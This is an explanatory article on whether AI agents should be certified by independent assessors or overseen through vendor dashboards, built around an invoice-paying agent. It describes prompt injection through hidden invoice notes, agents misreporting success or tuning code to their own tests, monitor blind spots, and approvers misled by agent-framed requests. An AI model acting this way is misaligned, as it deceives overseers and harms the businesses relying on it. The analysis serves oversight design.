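# Independent certification of AI agents and the conflict of interest in vendor oversight dashboards

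## Who builds, watches and certifies a company's AI agent

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions through tools, such as sending email or paying invoices, with limited human supervision. Companies often get their agents from a platform vendor, whose product lets customers build and run them. The same vendor commonly supplies the tools for supervising the agents: a log of what each agent did, software that grades the log, and an oversight dashboard that shows logs, scores and alerts. In independent certification, an assessor from outside the vendor examines the agent and issues a statement about it. People disagree about how much this adds and whether the assessor deserves more trust than the vendor.

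Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an AI agent that processes invoices in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting product. The agent monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, matches each to a known supplier, suggests how to book it and drafts the purchase document, which a person must approve. Microsoft built the agent, tested it on hundreds of invoice scenarios, runs automated quality checks on every invoice it processes, and provides the timeline where customers can review each step.

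A furniture wholesaler might give a similar agent, on a vendor's platform, more freedom. The agent may approve an invoice under £5,000 by itself if the invoice matches a purchase order and a delivery record, and the bank details match those on file. It must send any other invoice to a person. At the end of March, the vendor's dashboard shows that the agent followed this policy 98% of the time. One approval, for £4,180 of timber, shows where such a figure comes from.

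### From an action to a dashboard score

The model reads its instructions, the invoice and the results of earlier lookups, then writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool (here, one that approves a payment) and gives its arguments (supplier, amount, account number). The model does not move the money itself. The model's developer controls how it tends to respond. The vendor chooses which models the platform offers and what standing instructions they receive, and the wholesaler supplies the text of its policy.

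The harness then takes over. This is the software that runs the agent, calls its tools and usually records what the agent did. On a bought platform, the vendor controls it. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) describes how the harness parses the tool call, dispatches it to the payment system and returns the result to the model. The model's request therefore has no effect until the harness dispatches it. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that a harness may fail to dispatch a command the model requested, or may return only part of the output. The payment system belongs to the wholesaler, unless the accounting software comes from the same vendor as the agent, as it does with Microsoft's. Neither the wholesaler nor the vendor controls the bank.

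The harness also writes the log entry. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a full session log as containing the prompts, the model's reasoning, its replies, and every tool call with arguments and results. This record is detailed, but the harness is its only source. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A second review of the same code, using another vendor's model, also found none.

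Such records can have gaps that no one planned. One of the sixteen, a coding agent named SWE-agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, the harness refused the reply, asked for a single call, and saved a record that omitted both the reply and the refusal. Dai and colleagues found replies missing, for this or a similar reason, from the records of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one vendor's model. The runs were coding tasks in a test environment. Of all 365 unaltered records the team compared with an outside copy, only 33 would have misled a reader, but nothing in a record shows whether it is one of them.

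Microsoft scores live traffic "at a sampled rate" on Foundry, its platform for building agents, so on a platform like that the timber approval might never be graded. Customers can choose which measures to run, according to Microsoft's *Monitor and analyze AI Agent usage and performance*. The relevant measure for policy-following is Task Adherence, which Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* recommends for checking compliance in regulated settings. A language model acting as judge reads the agent's instructions and recorded messages, then returns a pass or a fail with a short reason. The customer picks the judge from among OpenAI's models. Microsoft lists Task Adherence as a preview feature, and does not recommend preview features for production use. Microsoft says customers can also write their own rubric for a judge model to apply, but the vendor still controls the sampling, the built-in graders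 and the screen on which the scores appear. Oracle likewise builds monitoring, evaluation and a performance dashboard into the studio where its customers make their agents.

In a set-up like this, 98% means that a judge model passed 98% of the sampled sessions based on what the harness recorded, not that 98% of payments were correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. For example, a travel-booking agent's transcript may end with a message saying that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

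Some graders check outcomes. For an agent that handles refunds, Microsoft suggests a simple program that checks whether the refund record exists. The wholesaler could similarly check its bank statement, which would confirm the payee and the £4,180. But the statement would not show whether the agent had looked at the purchase order before paying. For that, the wholesaler needs the harness's log or a purchasing system that keeps its own record of lookups.

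### Watching an agent and vouching for it

Monitoring tracks a running system's response times, errors and costs, and sends an alert when a score drops. Evaluation means testing, which Anthropic describes as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output. Dashboards blur the distinction because a judge model can grade live traffic continuously. Both mainly serve the people who run an agent and want to fix it. But one commenter quoted by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, argued that internal assessments also produce the logs and databases that an impartial outside auditor later needs.

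ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the two international bodies that write most technical standards, provides the standard vocabulary for the more formal activities. In an audit, someone gathers information about a thing and objectively evaluates how far it meets requirements set in advance. In attestation, the next step, someone decides that the thing has met the requirements and issues a statement saying so. (Computer security uses the word more narrowly, for protected hardware that signs a statement of which code it ran, which is called attested execution.) Certification is attestation by a third party. A usable certificate for an agent has to name the system, the criteria, and the scope and period that the assessor covered.

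ISO/IEC also separate verification, which confirms a claim about past events, from validation, which confirms a claim about an intended future use. The wholesaler's 98% figure covers March, but a company deciding whether to buy the agent mostly wants to know how it will perform next year, when the vendor may have changed the model.

Assessments are classified by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the provider or a consultant it controls assesses what the provider supplies. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest, as a purchaser does. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A vendor that assesses its own agent is therefore a first party, and its statement that the agent complies is called a declaration. The wholesaler is a second party when it checks the agent it bought, but it becomes a first party when it assures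 its bank or customers that the agent is under control, because it now runs the agent.

An oversight dashboard is hard to place in this scheme. The person reading it works for the customer, so the exercise looks like second-party assessment, but the provider supplied the record and very often the grader. The word "certification" is also used loosely. Microsoft writes that monitoring in Agent 365, its product for managing a company's agents, helps to ensure that they meet "Agent 365 certification standards". If Microsoft itself judges whether a Microsoft agent meets them, ISO/IEC would call the result a declaration. Agent 365 also covers agents that other firms build, and the right label for those is less clear.

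An accreditation body examines the certifier itself and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. The body's authority may come from a government, contracts or market acceptance, so a buyer can't tell much from the word "accredited" alone about whose authority is behind the certifier.

### A certified company and a certified agent

A vendor's sales page may list several certificates, none of which concerns the agent being sold. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, the way it governs the development, provision and use of AI. SOC 2 is an outside auditor's attestation about the controls around a defined service, such as those for security, availability and confidentiality. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs the scheme. Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, tells buyers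 that nothing in SOC 2 is specific to AI. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, also places agent-specific risks outside SOC 2's scope. One of these risks is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as the notes on an invoice.

A vendor can have both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, and the agent it supplies to a wholesaler can still pay the same timber invoice twice. The certificate would give some reason to think that the vendor has a procedure for handling such a failure, and the report might show that outsiders cannot easily get into the system that holds the logs. Neither measures how often the agent, with its particular tools and policy, approves a payment it should have passed to a person.

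A certificate of behaviour has to apply to one agent in one configuration. AIUC-1, a scheme that a start-up launched in 2025, aims to provide this. The configuration includes both the model and the harness. Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the two working together, and a change to either can change what the agent does. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered, and warns that a certificate for "the agent" without those details usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

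### Conflict of interest, and what independence consists of

A conflict of interest exists when someone who is supposed to assess something impartially has a stake in the result, whether or not they act on it. The vendor in the wholesaler's case sells the agent and wants the customer to renew, and it also produces the number the customer will use to decide. Even scrupulous engineers at the vendor have to make dozens of small choices, such as the passing threshold, the sampling rate, and what to do with a run that the judge could not parse, and each choice has an option that makes the product look better.

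ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another party's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. They explain objectivity as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. An assessor can have one without the other. For example, a firm that no vendor controls may still get its income from vendors who want good results.

An assessor can misjudge an AI agent because the evidence and the assessor's own tools may come from the party being assessed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) therefore splits the independence of an audit into separate questions, and most disputes about vendor dashboards concern one of these questions.

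- **Who controls the assessor?** This covers who appoints it, pays it, hosts its software and can give it instructions.
- **Who wrote the evidence?** Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, observe that whether anyone can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. An agent's log, by default, has no independent counterpart. A log whose later alteration an outsider can detect deals with changes, though not with what the harness never wrote down.
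- **Does the assessor share the agent's blind spots?** Two systems that use the same model family, connectors or safety filters tend to miss the same faults. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's note fools the agent, Ghanem and Al-Bander expect it to fool a monitor from the same model family as well.

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. In an example from Ghanem and Al-Bander, a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's own reports. The audit is worth very little, even though there is nothing wrong with the appointment.

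They also describe a purchasing agent that writes a monthly report on its own exceptions, and say that most dashboards provide this kind of self-report. They don't survey dashboards, and the remark is too harsh on a platform with a separate judge model. It is more accurate about the evidence, since a separate judge still reads what the vendor's harness wrote.

The wholesaler can answer some of this itself. Its vendor controls the grading and wrote the log, and if the agent and judge both run on OpenAI models, they may well share blind spots. People disagree about what should follow. One view is that the platform vendor is well placed to oversee the agents that run on its product. Microsoft takes this view when it presents built-in monitoring as a source of transparency and accountability. Others think a separate assessor should certify agents, using records that the vendor cannot quietly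 change. Still others distrust the outside certifier too, because an assessor picked by the vendor has its own conflict of interest. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this argument about the developers of the most advanced models.

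## The case for oversight supplied by the platform vendor

The vendors' case begins with their access to information about the agent. A platform vendor can look up which model version handled an invoice, what standing instructions that model received and which tool calls the harness refused, all while the agent is still running. Outsiders often have to guess. For example, *AI Agents*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, could not establish which guardrails run in the background of the agents from ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to large companies. That could be a reason to make ServiceNow disclose more, but until it does, its own engineers are the people who can identify those guardrails.

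A vendor can also stop an action before it takes effect, whereas an auditor who arrives in June can't stop a payment made in March. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs agents on a service named Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that a gateway intercepts the traffic between an agent and its tools and checks each request against the customer's rules before letting it through. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a user named John process refunds of less than $500. The wholesaler could similarly cap automatic payments at £5,000. Because the rules sit outside the agent's code, the cap would hold even if a hidden instruction in an invoice led the model to request £40,000. But a rule like this can check only the arguments of the tool call and details of the user. It can't check whether the timber arrived,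 so that part of the policy still depends on the model.

Oversight inside the platform also makes it quicker to fix a fault once it is found. Salesforce, whose agent platform is Agentforce, illustrates this with an invented resort in its training unit *Investigate Agent Sessions and Intents*. The resort's agent scores 2.8 out of 5 on questions about cancellations and hands 67% of those conversations to a person. An administrator opens the worst sessions, follows the agent's steps and finds that it has been combining two incomplete help articles. He replaces them with one, changes the agent's instructions, tests the new version and releases it. Three weeks later the score is 4.3 and the agent hands over 28% of the conversations. Although the figures are invented, the sequence is plausible, and a quarterly report from a certifier would be a poor substitute for this kind of access.

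Vendors have commercial reasons to do all this well. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said that most customers feel unable to use agents for their most valuable and critical work, according to Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Vendors sell more agents if they remove this worry and fewer if their agents fail in public. But this pressure applies only to failures that customers notice, so a wholesaler that never spots a double payment has no reason to leave over it.

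The threat of liability is weaker than it sounds. ServiceNow's *Monitoring and evaluating AI systems* makes customers responsible for testing the product for accuracy and harm, and does not guarantee that ServiceNow has fully tested it for their purposes. Fin describes a "shared responsibility model" in which the vendor secures the agent and the customer configures what each action can access. In a dispute over the timber payment, a vendor with terms like these would probably first examine the wholesaler's settings.

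### What the products offer

Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365 as a "control plane" for agents and has since put it on general sale (Microsoft, 2026). It starts with an inventory of agents built by Microsoft, its partners or the customer's own staff, along with some from other companies' platforms. A preview feature adds agents running on Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to WWT's *Microsoft Agent 365, now generally available, expands capabilities and integrations*, a reprint of Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft says the overview screen highlights agents that have no owner, carry high-severity security risks or produce errors, and that administrators can set rules to block risky agents automatically.

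This is useful for a company that has lost count of its agents, and no outside certifier offers it. But the coverage is incomplete, and several of the usage and error figures start only when the customer activates its licences. Microsoft's *Agent 365 integration* warns that without a licence and accepted terms, no data arrives from agents built in Foundry, even if the customer has switched logging on. Pentyala (2026) notes in *Microsoft Agent 365* that for agents built in Foundry or SharePoint, the "Block" button affects availability only in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. An administrator who blocks a Foundry invoice agent may therefore not have stopped it from working elsewhere.

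ServiceNow's equivalent is Super Intelligence Control Tower, until recently called AI Control Tower. ServiceNow's *Exploring Super Intelligence Control Tower* describes an inventory that covers ServiceNow and the three largest clouds, and a set procedure that takes each agent through assessment, testing and deployment, with a named reviewer approving each stage. The product scores live sessions automatically, and staff investigate the low scores. ServiceNow says that in tests before release, a language model reads the log of each run and judges whether the agent finished the job or only reported success. This is the right thing to check, but the model's judgment is limited to what the log records.

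Agentforce has the most detailed traces of the three. For each conversation, an administrator can see what the agent retrieved, which actions it took, how long each step lasted and why the judge model gave its score. The trace is available immediately, but the analysis of what the user wanted typically takes four to five hours after the session closes. Salesforce notes that the session table omits sessions created by email, which would matter to a company whose agent works from a mailbox.

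Customers can take some of this data off the platform. Agent 365 lets them export agents' interactions and preserve them for legal or regulatory purposes, according to *IM Agent365 Partner Playcard*, a feature list from the distributor Ingram Micro. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes how to download a full session, including scores, in OpenTelemetry, an open format that most monitoring tools accept. The beta version returns one session per request, and only sessions that began in the previous 72 hours.

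### How a dashboard score is made

AWS documents its scoring in enough detail for a reader to trace a figure from start to finish. Other platforms differ in detail, but their scoring involves most of the same choices.

1. The customer chooses which sessions to grade. AWS's *Create online evaluation* lets it select the logs, add up to five filters and set a sampling rate between 0.01% and 100%. The default is 10%. In AWS's sample code a rate of 1.0 means 1%, which a hurried engineer could easily read as "all of them".

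2. The customer picks up to ten graders. For the built-in ones, AWS fixes the judge model, its instructions and its scale, as AWS's *Evaluators* explains. Customers can also write their own instructions for a judge model, or replace the judge with an ordinary program. AWS offers graders from two open-source libraries as well, under the label "third-party". By default these run on the same AWS-operated model as the built-in graders, according to AWS's *Third-party evaluators*, so the label tells a buyer who wrote the test and nothing about who runs it.

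3. The judge scores each session. On some platforms a threshold then turns the score into a pass or a fail. In Microsoft's *Automated evaluation with cloud evaluators*, a training exercise, GPT-4.1 marks answers from 1 to 5 and the default threshold is 3. An agent whose answers all earn a 4 therefore shows the same 100% as one whose answers all earn a 5.

4. The platform averages the results. AWS's *Understanding results and output* gives an example with 50 sessions, of which the graders scored 47 and failed on three. The average for reaching the user's goal is 0.72, and it covers only the 47. Had the other three scored zero the average would be 0.68, and with full marks it would be 0.74. AWS reports the number of failed sessions next to the average, so a careful reader can work this out.

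5. The dashboard displays the figure, and an alarm goes off if it crosses a line. On AgentCore the customer draws that line, according to AWS's *Agent details*. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, flags an agent when fewer than 80% of its evaluations pass on a given measure.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent handled 3,000 invoices in March, one per session, and the platform graded a random 10% of them. The judge passed 288, failed 6 and returned an error on the remaining 6. The dashboard divides 288 by 294 and shows 98%. Counting the errors as failures would have given 96%. Even with a perfect judge, the 95% confidence interval for the month's pass rate runs from roughly 96% to 99%. If the ungraded invoices failed at the same rate as the graded ones, they contain about 55 policy breaches that the dashboard can't identify.

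Grading the whole month afterwards would not be simple either. AWS's tool for scoring past sessions handles only the 500 most recent per job, so a job run on the wholesaler's March sessions would cover only about the last five days of the month.

The customer controls more of the grading than the phrase "self-grading" implies. On AgentCore, the customer sets the sample, the filters and the alarm, and can supply its own graders. AWS locks a customer's own grader while a live evaluation is using it, so nobody can make the wording more lenient partway through. However, the customer can't edit the built-in judges or choose which version of the open-source graders it gets, because AWS handles the upgrades. If a score from one of those open-source graders rises between March and June, the agent may have improved or the grader may have changed. Many customers probably accept every default, which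 leaves nearly all the choices to the vendor.

### Badges that a platform awards

Some platforms go further and certify agents themselves, as the consulting firm Accenture does for the Agent Gallery on its AI Refinery platform. Accenture's *AI Governance* describes two ratings for each certified agent. The first, from 1 to 5, records how autonomous the agent is and what role that leaves for the user, such as collaborator or observer. The second is a readiness level from L1 to L7, where L4 means a pilot, L5 production, and L7 regulated use with a full audit trail. Agents have to earn grades for performance on synthetic and real-world data, for working with other systems, and for security, including the detection of prompt injection.

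The badge applies to a particular agent, unlike a certificate for the vendor's management system, and it states how much people should supervise that agent. But Accenture defines the levels, awards them and runs the gallery, so a badge on one of its own agents is only a self-declaration. Accenture is more independent when it assesses another company's agent, though it still has an interest in filling the gallery.

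Accenture also claims that the L7 audit trail "directly satisfies" the technical documentation duty for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. This claim is too strong because the Act also requires documentation of how the developers designed and tested the system, which a log of its later actions cannot provide.

In Agent 365 and ServiceNow's Control Tower, the customer's own administrators decide whether to admit an agent. The platform only supplies the form and routes the request, although these approval steps can look like certification too.

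### Speed, cost and certificates that go out of date

The economic argument for vendor oversight is that outside assessment is slow and expensive, and is out of date by the time it is finished. Microsoft warns that even small changes in input or configuration can have unexpected results. If a vendor updates its agent weekly and an assessor needs six weeks from the first test to the final report, the report describes a version six updates old. According to Fin, AIUC-1, the certification scheme for individual agents, requires adversarial testing every quarter, in which time a vendor that updates weekly would release 13 versions. The vendor can test every one of them. Microsoft advises its customers to run evaluations automatically at each model update, and Oracle's *Monitor and Evaluate AI Agents* gives similar advice.

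AWS argues that grading an agent involves a lot of work besides the grading itself. Someone has to assemble test cases, host the judge models, convert the agent's records into a usable format and build the charts, and the work multiplies with each agent. HKU SPACE's *Build reliable AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations*, a repost of an AWS article, says that development teams end up spending more time maintaining these tools than acting on the results. AWS is describing companies that build their own tools, but an outside assessor who starts afresh with every vendor would have even more to do. This is a good argument for using the vendor's tools, but a weaker one for letting the vendor issue the verdict, since an assessor could run its own test cases on the same tools.

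Vendor grading is also expensive. Splunk's *The Tokenomics of Trust* says that judging an agent's work with a leading model costs nearly as much as the work itself, and that teams therefore sample 10% or less. Splunk has a reason to stress the expense because it is promoting a cheaper way to grade, but AWS's default sampling rate is also 10%. Monitoring of this sort runs continuously but leaves most of what the agent does ungraded.

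The usual reply to the argument from speed is that monitoring and certification do different jobs. Through monitoring, the wholesaler learns the same day that something has broken. A certificate is for people who can't log in to the dashboard, such as the wholesaler's bank, its insurer or the next company thinking of buying the agent, and who want to know whether someone competent, with nothing to sell them, has examined it. Even ServiceNow's boldest claim on the subject, that live monitoring replaces periodic audits, covers only the analysis of return on investment (APMdigest, *ServiceNow Expands AI Control Tower*).

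Weekly updates also make the vendor's own figures out of date. An assessor can avoid this problem by concentrating on the parts that change slowly, such as the payment cap, the list of people who can alter it and the procedure for testing updates. The assessor can also make the certificate lapse if the vendor releases a new model without rerunning an agreed set of tests. The argument from speed is decisive against a certificate that an assessor issues once and never revisits, but much weaker against one with conditions like these.

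### What a careful deployer can check already

The wholesaler can run its own checks without waiting for a certifier, and the cheapest is an ordinary program. AWS lets customers write graders in code that can query outside systems. The wholesaler could write one that fetches each payment from its bank and each order from its purchasing system, then compares the amount, the supplier and the account number. Such a grader costs very little to run compared with a judge model, so it can cover all 3,000 invoices.

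The wholesaler can check the evaluators that grade questions needing judgement. Customers can replicate the built-in evaluators with ones they control, according to AWS's *Cross region inference*, and can run the same instructions on a different model. If two judge models from different developers disagree about 20 of the 300 sampled sessions, a bookkeeper can read those 20 in an afternoon. The bookkeeper should also read some that both models passed, because they can make the same mistake. In Salesforce's story, the administrator reads 15 recent sessions himself after the scores improve.

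Planted invoices reveal even more, because the wholesaler knows in advance how the agent should handle them. In a test copy of its accounts, it could send the agent an invoice for £5,001, one with a single digit changed in the bank details and a duplicate of one already paid. The agent should refer all three to a person. If it pays one, the agent is at fault, and if the dashboard then passes that session, so is the grader. The wholesaler should repeat the test after every model update. It can also test new payment rules before enforcing them, because AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* includes a mode that records which calls a rule would have blocked but lets them all through.

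The wholesaler should also start keeping its own copies of the logs now. On Agentforce, it would have to run the export at least every three days because of the 72-hour limit, and fetch the sessions one at a time. The copies will lack anything the harness failed to record, but the wholesaler can compare them with the vendor's version if it and the vendor later disagree about what happened. All of this takes an engineer's time, and a company that bought an agent to save on bookkeeping may not have an engineer.

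## The case for keeping certification separate from the platform

Accountants and security engineers have long held that whoever carries out a transaction should not also vouch for it. For AI agents, this means the company whose software makes and records the decisions should not certify them. There are three arguments for this principle: the vendor gains from a good grade, a builder who checks its own work repeats the same mistakes, and no one's account of events can corroborate itself. These arguments call for different remedies, and only the one about incentives clearly requires the certifier to be a different company.

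### Incentives, blind spots and corroboration

The vendor benefits from a good score, so it has an incentive to make choices such as leaving the six ungraded sessions out of the March figure. This gives a buyer a reason to trust the figure less, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

Blind spots arise even when nobody stands to gain. Suppose the vendor's engineers take "matches a purchase order" to mean that the supplier and the total agree, and forget about quantities. They will build the agent on that reading and write the tests on it too, so an invoice that charges the full £4,180 for half the timber passes both. Someone who starts from the wholesaler's written policy is more likely to notice. NASA reports that problems in the software of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station surfaced well into operations, although its best engineers had worked on both, and that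 new tools and perspectives turn up more. (This is the agency's independent checking programme describing its own value.)

But another employee of the vendor could also bring different assumptions to the check. An outside firm that works from the vendor's documentation and runs the vendor's model might share more of the vendor's blind spots than that employee does.

The argument about corroboration holds even if the vendor is honest and careful. Zhao and colleagues prove it by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent takes two actions, both authorised. In the other, it also takes a third, unauthorised action that its log omits. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from it whether the agent stayed within its authority. A record from a system outside the vendor's control, such as a mail gateway or the wholesaler's bank, can show whether the third action happened.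 The proof assumes that the outside record is accurate and that the audited party invents no actions.

This is the most rigorous of the three arguments and also the narrowest. It shows that a claim about what an agent did needs a second source, but it doesn't settle who should do the grading, since a vendor with access to the bank's records could make the comparison itself. *Task-State Governance* (2026) builds a similar check into agents that operate software through its screens, because such agents often report success too early. A separate verifier that isn't shown the agent's reasoning checks fresh screenshots for evidence that the intended change happened and that protected fields stayed the same.

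### Separation of duties

The computer-security version of the principle owes much to a 1987 paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They argued that military security is mostly about secrecy, while businesses worry more about fraud and error. In their purchasing example, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and approve the payment, so the books should match the stock in the warehouse unless some of those people conspire. An AI agent that both records invoices and approves their payment combines two of these jobs.

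In the Clark–Wilson model, important data can change only through approved procedures, such as a program that posts an invoice to the accounts. Someone must certify that each procedure is correct, and anyone who may certify a procedure may not run it. Introducing and using a crooked procedure therefore takes at least two people. Several security bodies responded to the paper by sponsoring a meeting that October, which is recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

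A vendor that both runs and certifies an agent breaks the Clark–Wilson rule if the vendor counts as one person. But Clark and Wilson were writing about individuals, so a vendor could comply by giving certification to a team that has no power to run the agent. Not every sound system follows the rule, either. Nash and Poland described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that failed the Clark–Wilson rules despite a sensible separation of duties.

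The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) goes further in its standard 1012, on checking software. The edition from IEEE (2005) defines three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to test, how and when, and can report its findings without the developer's approval. Financial independence means that the developer doesn't control the budget. IEEE then grades five common arrangements:

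| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Full | Full | Full |
| Modified | An organisation that reports to the lead contractor | Full | Partial | Full |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works alongside the developers | Partial | Full | Full |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the product | Partial | Partial | Partial |
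| Embedded | The developer's staff, alongside the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

A vendor that grades its own agents is in one of the last two rows. IEEE does not forbid this. It notes that organisations use in-house checkers when their knowledge of the system outweighs the benefits of objectivity. It generally expects the classical arrangement where a failure could cause deaths, a failed mission or large financial losses. It also warns that an outside assessor who borrows the vendor's tools should test them first, because a fault in the tools may hide a fault in the product.

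IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition, but the three kinds of independence remain in use. NASA's handbook page *SWE-141* requires all three and bars any checker that belongs to a company associated with the developer. The requirement covers only the agency's most important projects, such as human spaceflight and missions that cost over $1 billion, and a project that can't afford the checking can ask for a waiver. By default, NASA's own facility does the checking. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is closer to second-party than third-party assessment, because NASA is usually the customer for the software. The wholesaler would do the equivalent by hiring its own tester.

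### A builder, a verifier and a human

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, adapt these ideas to agents that write software. Such an agent often writes both the program and its tests, fixes whatever fails, and reports that the work is ready. Passing tests can mislead because the agent may have tuned the program to the tests, based both on the same misreading of the specification, or tested only what it happened to think of.

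Sion and April therefore divide the work. The builder writes the program, and the verifier produces evidence about whether the program meets the specification. A human approves a "Verification Contract", which lists in advance what the verifier has to demonstrate, and decides at the end whether to release the program. One requirement in their example is that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction. They set five principles for the arrangement:

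1. The builder's own tests never count as sufficient evidence.
2. The builder does not see the verifier's tests. It receives only failures that it can reproduce, because it might otherwise tune the program to the tests.
3. The verifier writes its first set of tests from the specification and freezes them before it sees the program.
4. The verifier demonstrates faults but does not repair them, since repairing would make it a second builder.
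5. The report states, for each requirement, what remains unverified, and the decision to release stays with a human.

They also reject a single overall trust score, because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence. The wholesaler's 98% is roughly such a score.

The three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012 need some adapting for agents. For Sion and April, technical independence means that the verifier doesn't share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and perhaps uses a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's software can't start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace financial independence with independence of incentives, which means that nobody should reward the verifier for approving the program.

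They tested part of this on three small services. They wrote one themselves, and models from two other developers wrote the rest. The services contained 46 planted faults that a basic set of tests would miss. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the builder. One verifier was the same model in a fresh conversation, and another was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each service went through five runs.

Averaged over the services, the builder's own tests caught about 85% of the planted faults, and the same model, verifying in a fresh conversation, caught about 95%. The fresh verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder did better on one, and they tied on 34 (p = 0.006). The builder tended to miss faults in behavior it had implemented correctly but not tested. In the payments service, for example, it correctly tied the key that prevents duplicate payments to the user but never tested this, so its tests missed the fault in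 every run when the key was tied to the login session instead.

GPT-5.5 caught about 85% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests. It did worse than the fresh Claude verifier on 13 faults and better on none. This suggests that a second provider's model isn't automatically a better check, but the comparison covered only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester.

The extra checking also raised false alarms. A rule that every test must pass would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases with the fresh Claude verifier. Many of these blocks occurred because the researchers' harness couldn't run one common type of test and counted each such test as a failure. The problem was discovered after the builder rejected the complaints. With those tests running properly, the rule would still have blocked 8 of the 15.

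The study supports the argument about blind spots in the version where the builder gets the work right but leaves gaps in its tests. All the builder's finished programs were correct, so there was no bad release for a verifier to stop. Sion and April did not test the contract or the human's decision. The successful verifier was independent only in that it had a fresh conversation, which any vendor could open for itself. The result is a good reason to separate the checker from the builder's working context, but it has little bearing on whether the checker should work for another company.

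### The practitioners' version

*The Unattested Agent* opens a series of essays by someone who has spent more than twenty years as a chief information security officer. Its sequel, *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest*, rejects the usual answer that companies need more logging. Copying an agent's log into a secure central store protects it from later changes, but the platform still determines what the log records. A human employee leaves traces in door systems, email servers and file stores that they don't control, but when an agent makes ten tool calls in two seconds, one platform may hold the only record of them.

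The point holds for lookups inside the platform, but not for payments, which the wholesaler's bank records separately however fast the agent works.

The essay supports its principle with analogies from other industries, but they don't all support it. A flight recorder keeps its record separately from the pilot, but the airline owns it. The claim that the pilot cannot disable it is too strong, since on many airliners the crew can cut its power at a circuit breaker. A vendor could reply that the harness already is the flight recorder, because the model usually can't edit the harness's log. But the harness lacks the system around a flight recorder, in which regulators specify what the recorder must capture and government investigators read it after a crash.

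Drug manufacturing fits the argument less well. The essay describes an independent quality process separate from the production line. The process is separate from the line, but the people who approve a batch often work for the manufacturer, which government inspectors then check. This is self-certification under supervision, which is closer to what a platform vendor might propose for itself. The essay also cites Enron as a company that certified its own integrity, but Enron had an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen.

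*You Cannot Certify Yourself*, an essay from a company that sells AI governance software, ranks checks in four tiers. In the lowest, a system assesses itself. In the second, a similar model reviews it. In the third, the verifier shares no context with the system and applies criteria the system can't change. The highest tier checks every possible case, which is impossible for an agent that reads invoices in ordinary language because nobody can list every invoice a supplier might send.

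The third tier is more useful, but the essay defines it by how the software is structured, not by who owns it. AWS's gateway would arguably qualify because it can enforce a payment cap, so a vendor can meet this standard for some rules on its own platform.

People who argue for separation often have commercial interests too. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to agents that plan, carry out and evaluate their own work, and proposes splitting these powers among separate branches on a blockchain. Ruan works for the foundation behind that blockchain, which has its own token.

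### Whether a human approver is an independent check

Vendors often respond to concerns about self-certification by pointing to the person who approves important actions. *You Cannot Certify Yourself* argues that this person usually sees only what the model reports, so the approval amounts to "the model casting a vote through a human proxy".

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant experiment. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request alone doesn't reveal the problem.

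Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Those who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the harmful requests. The approval rate was 43% with the exact details of the tool call, and 33% when the user's original instructions and a full log of events were added. With these additions, the median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16. The rate was 24% with a display that linked the evidence to its consequences, but the difference from the plain log could be due to chance.

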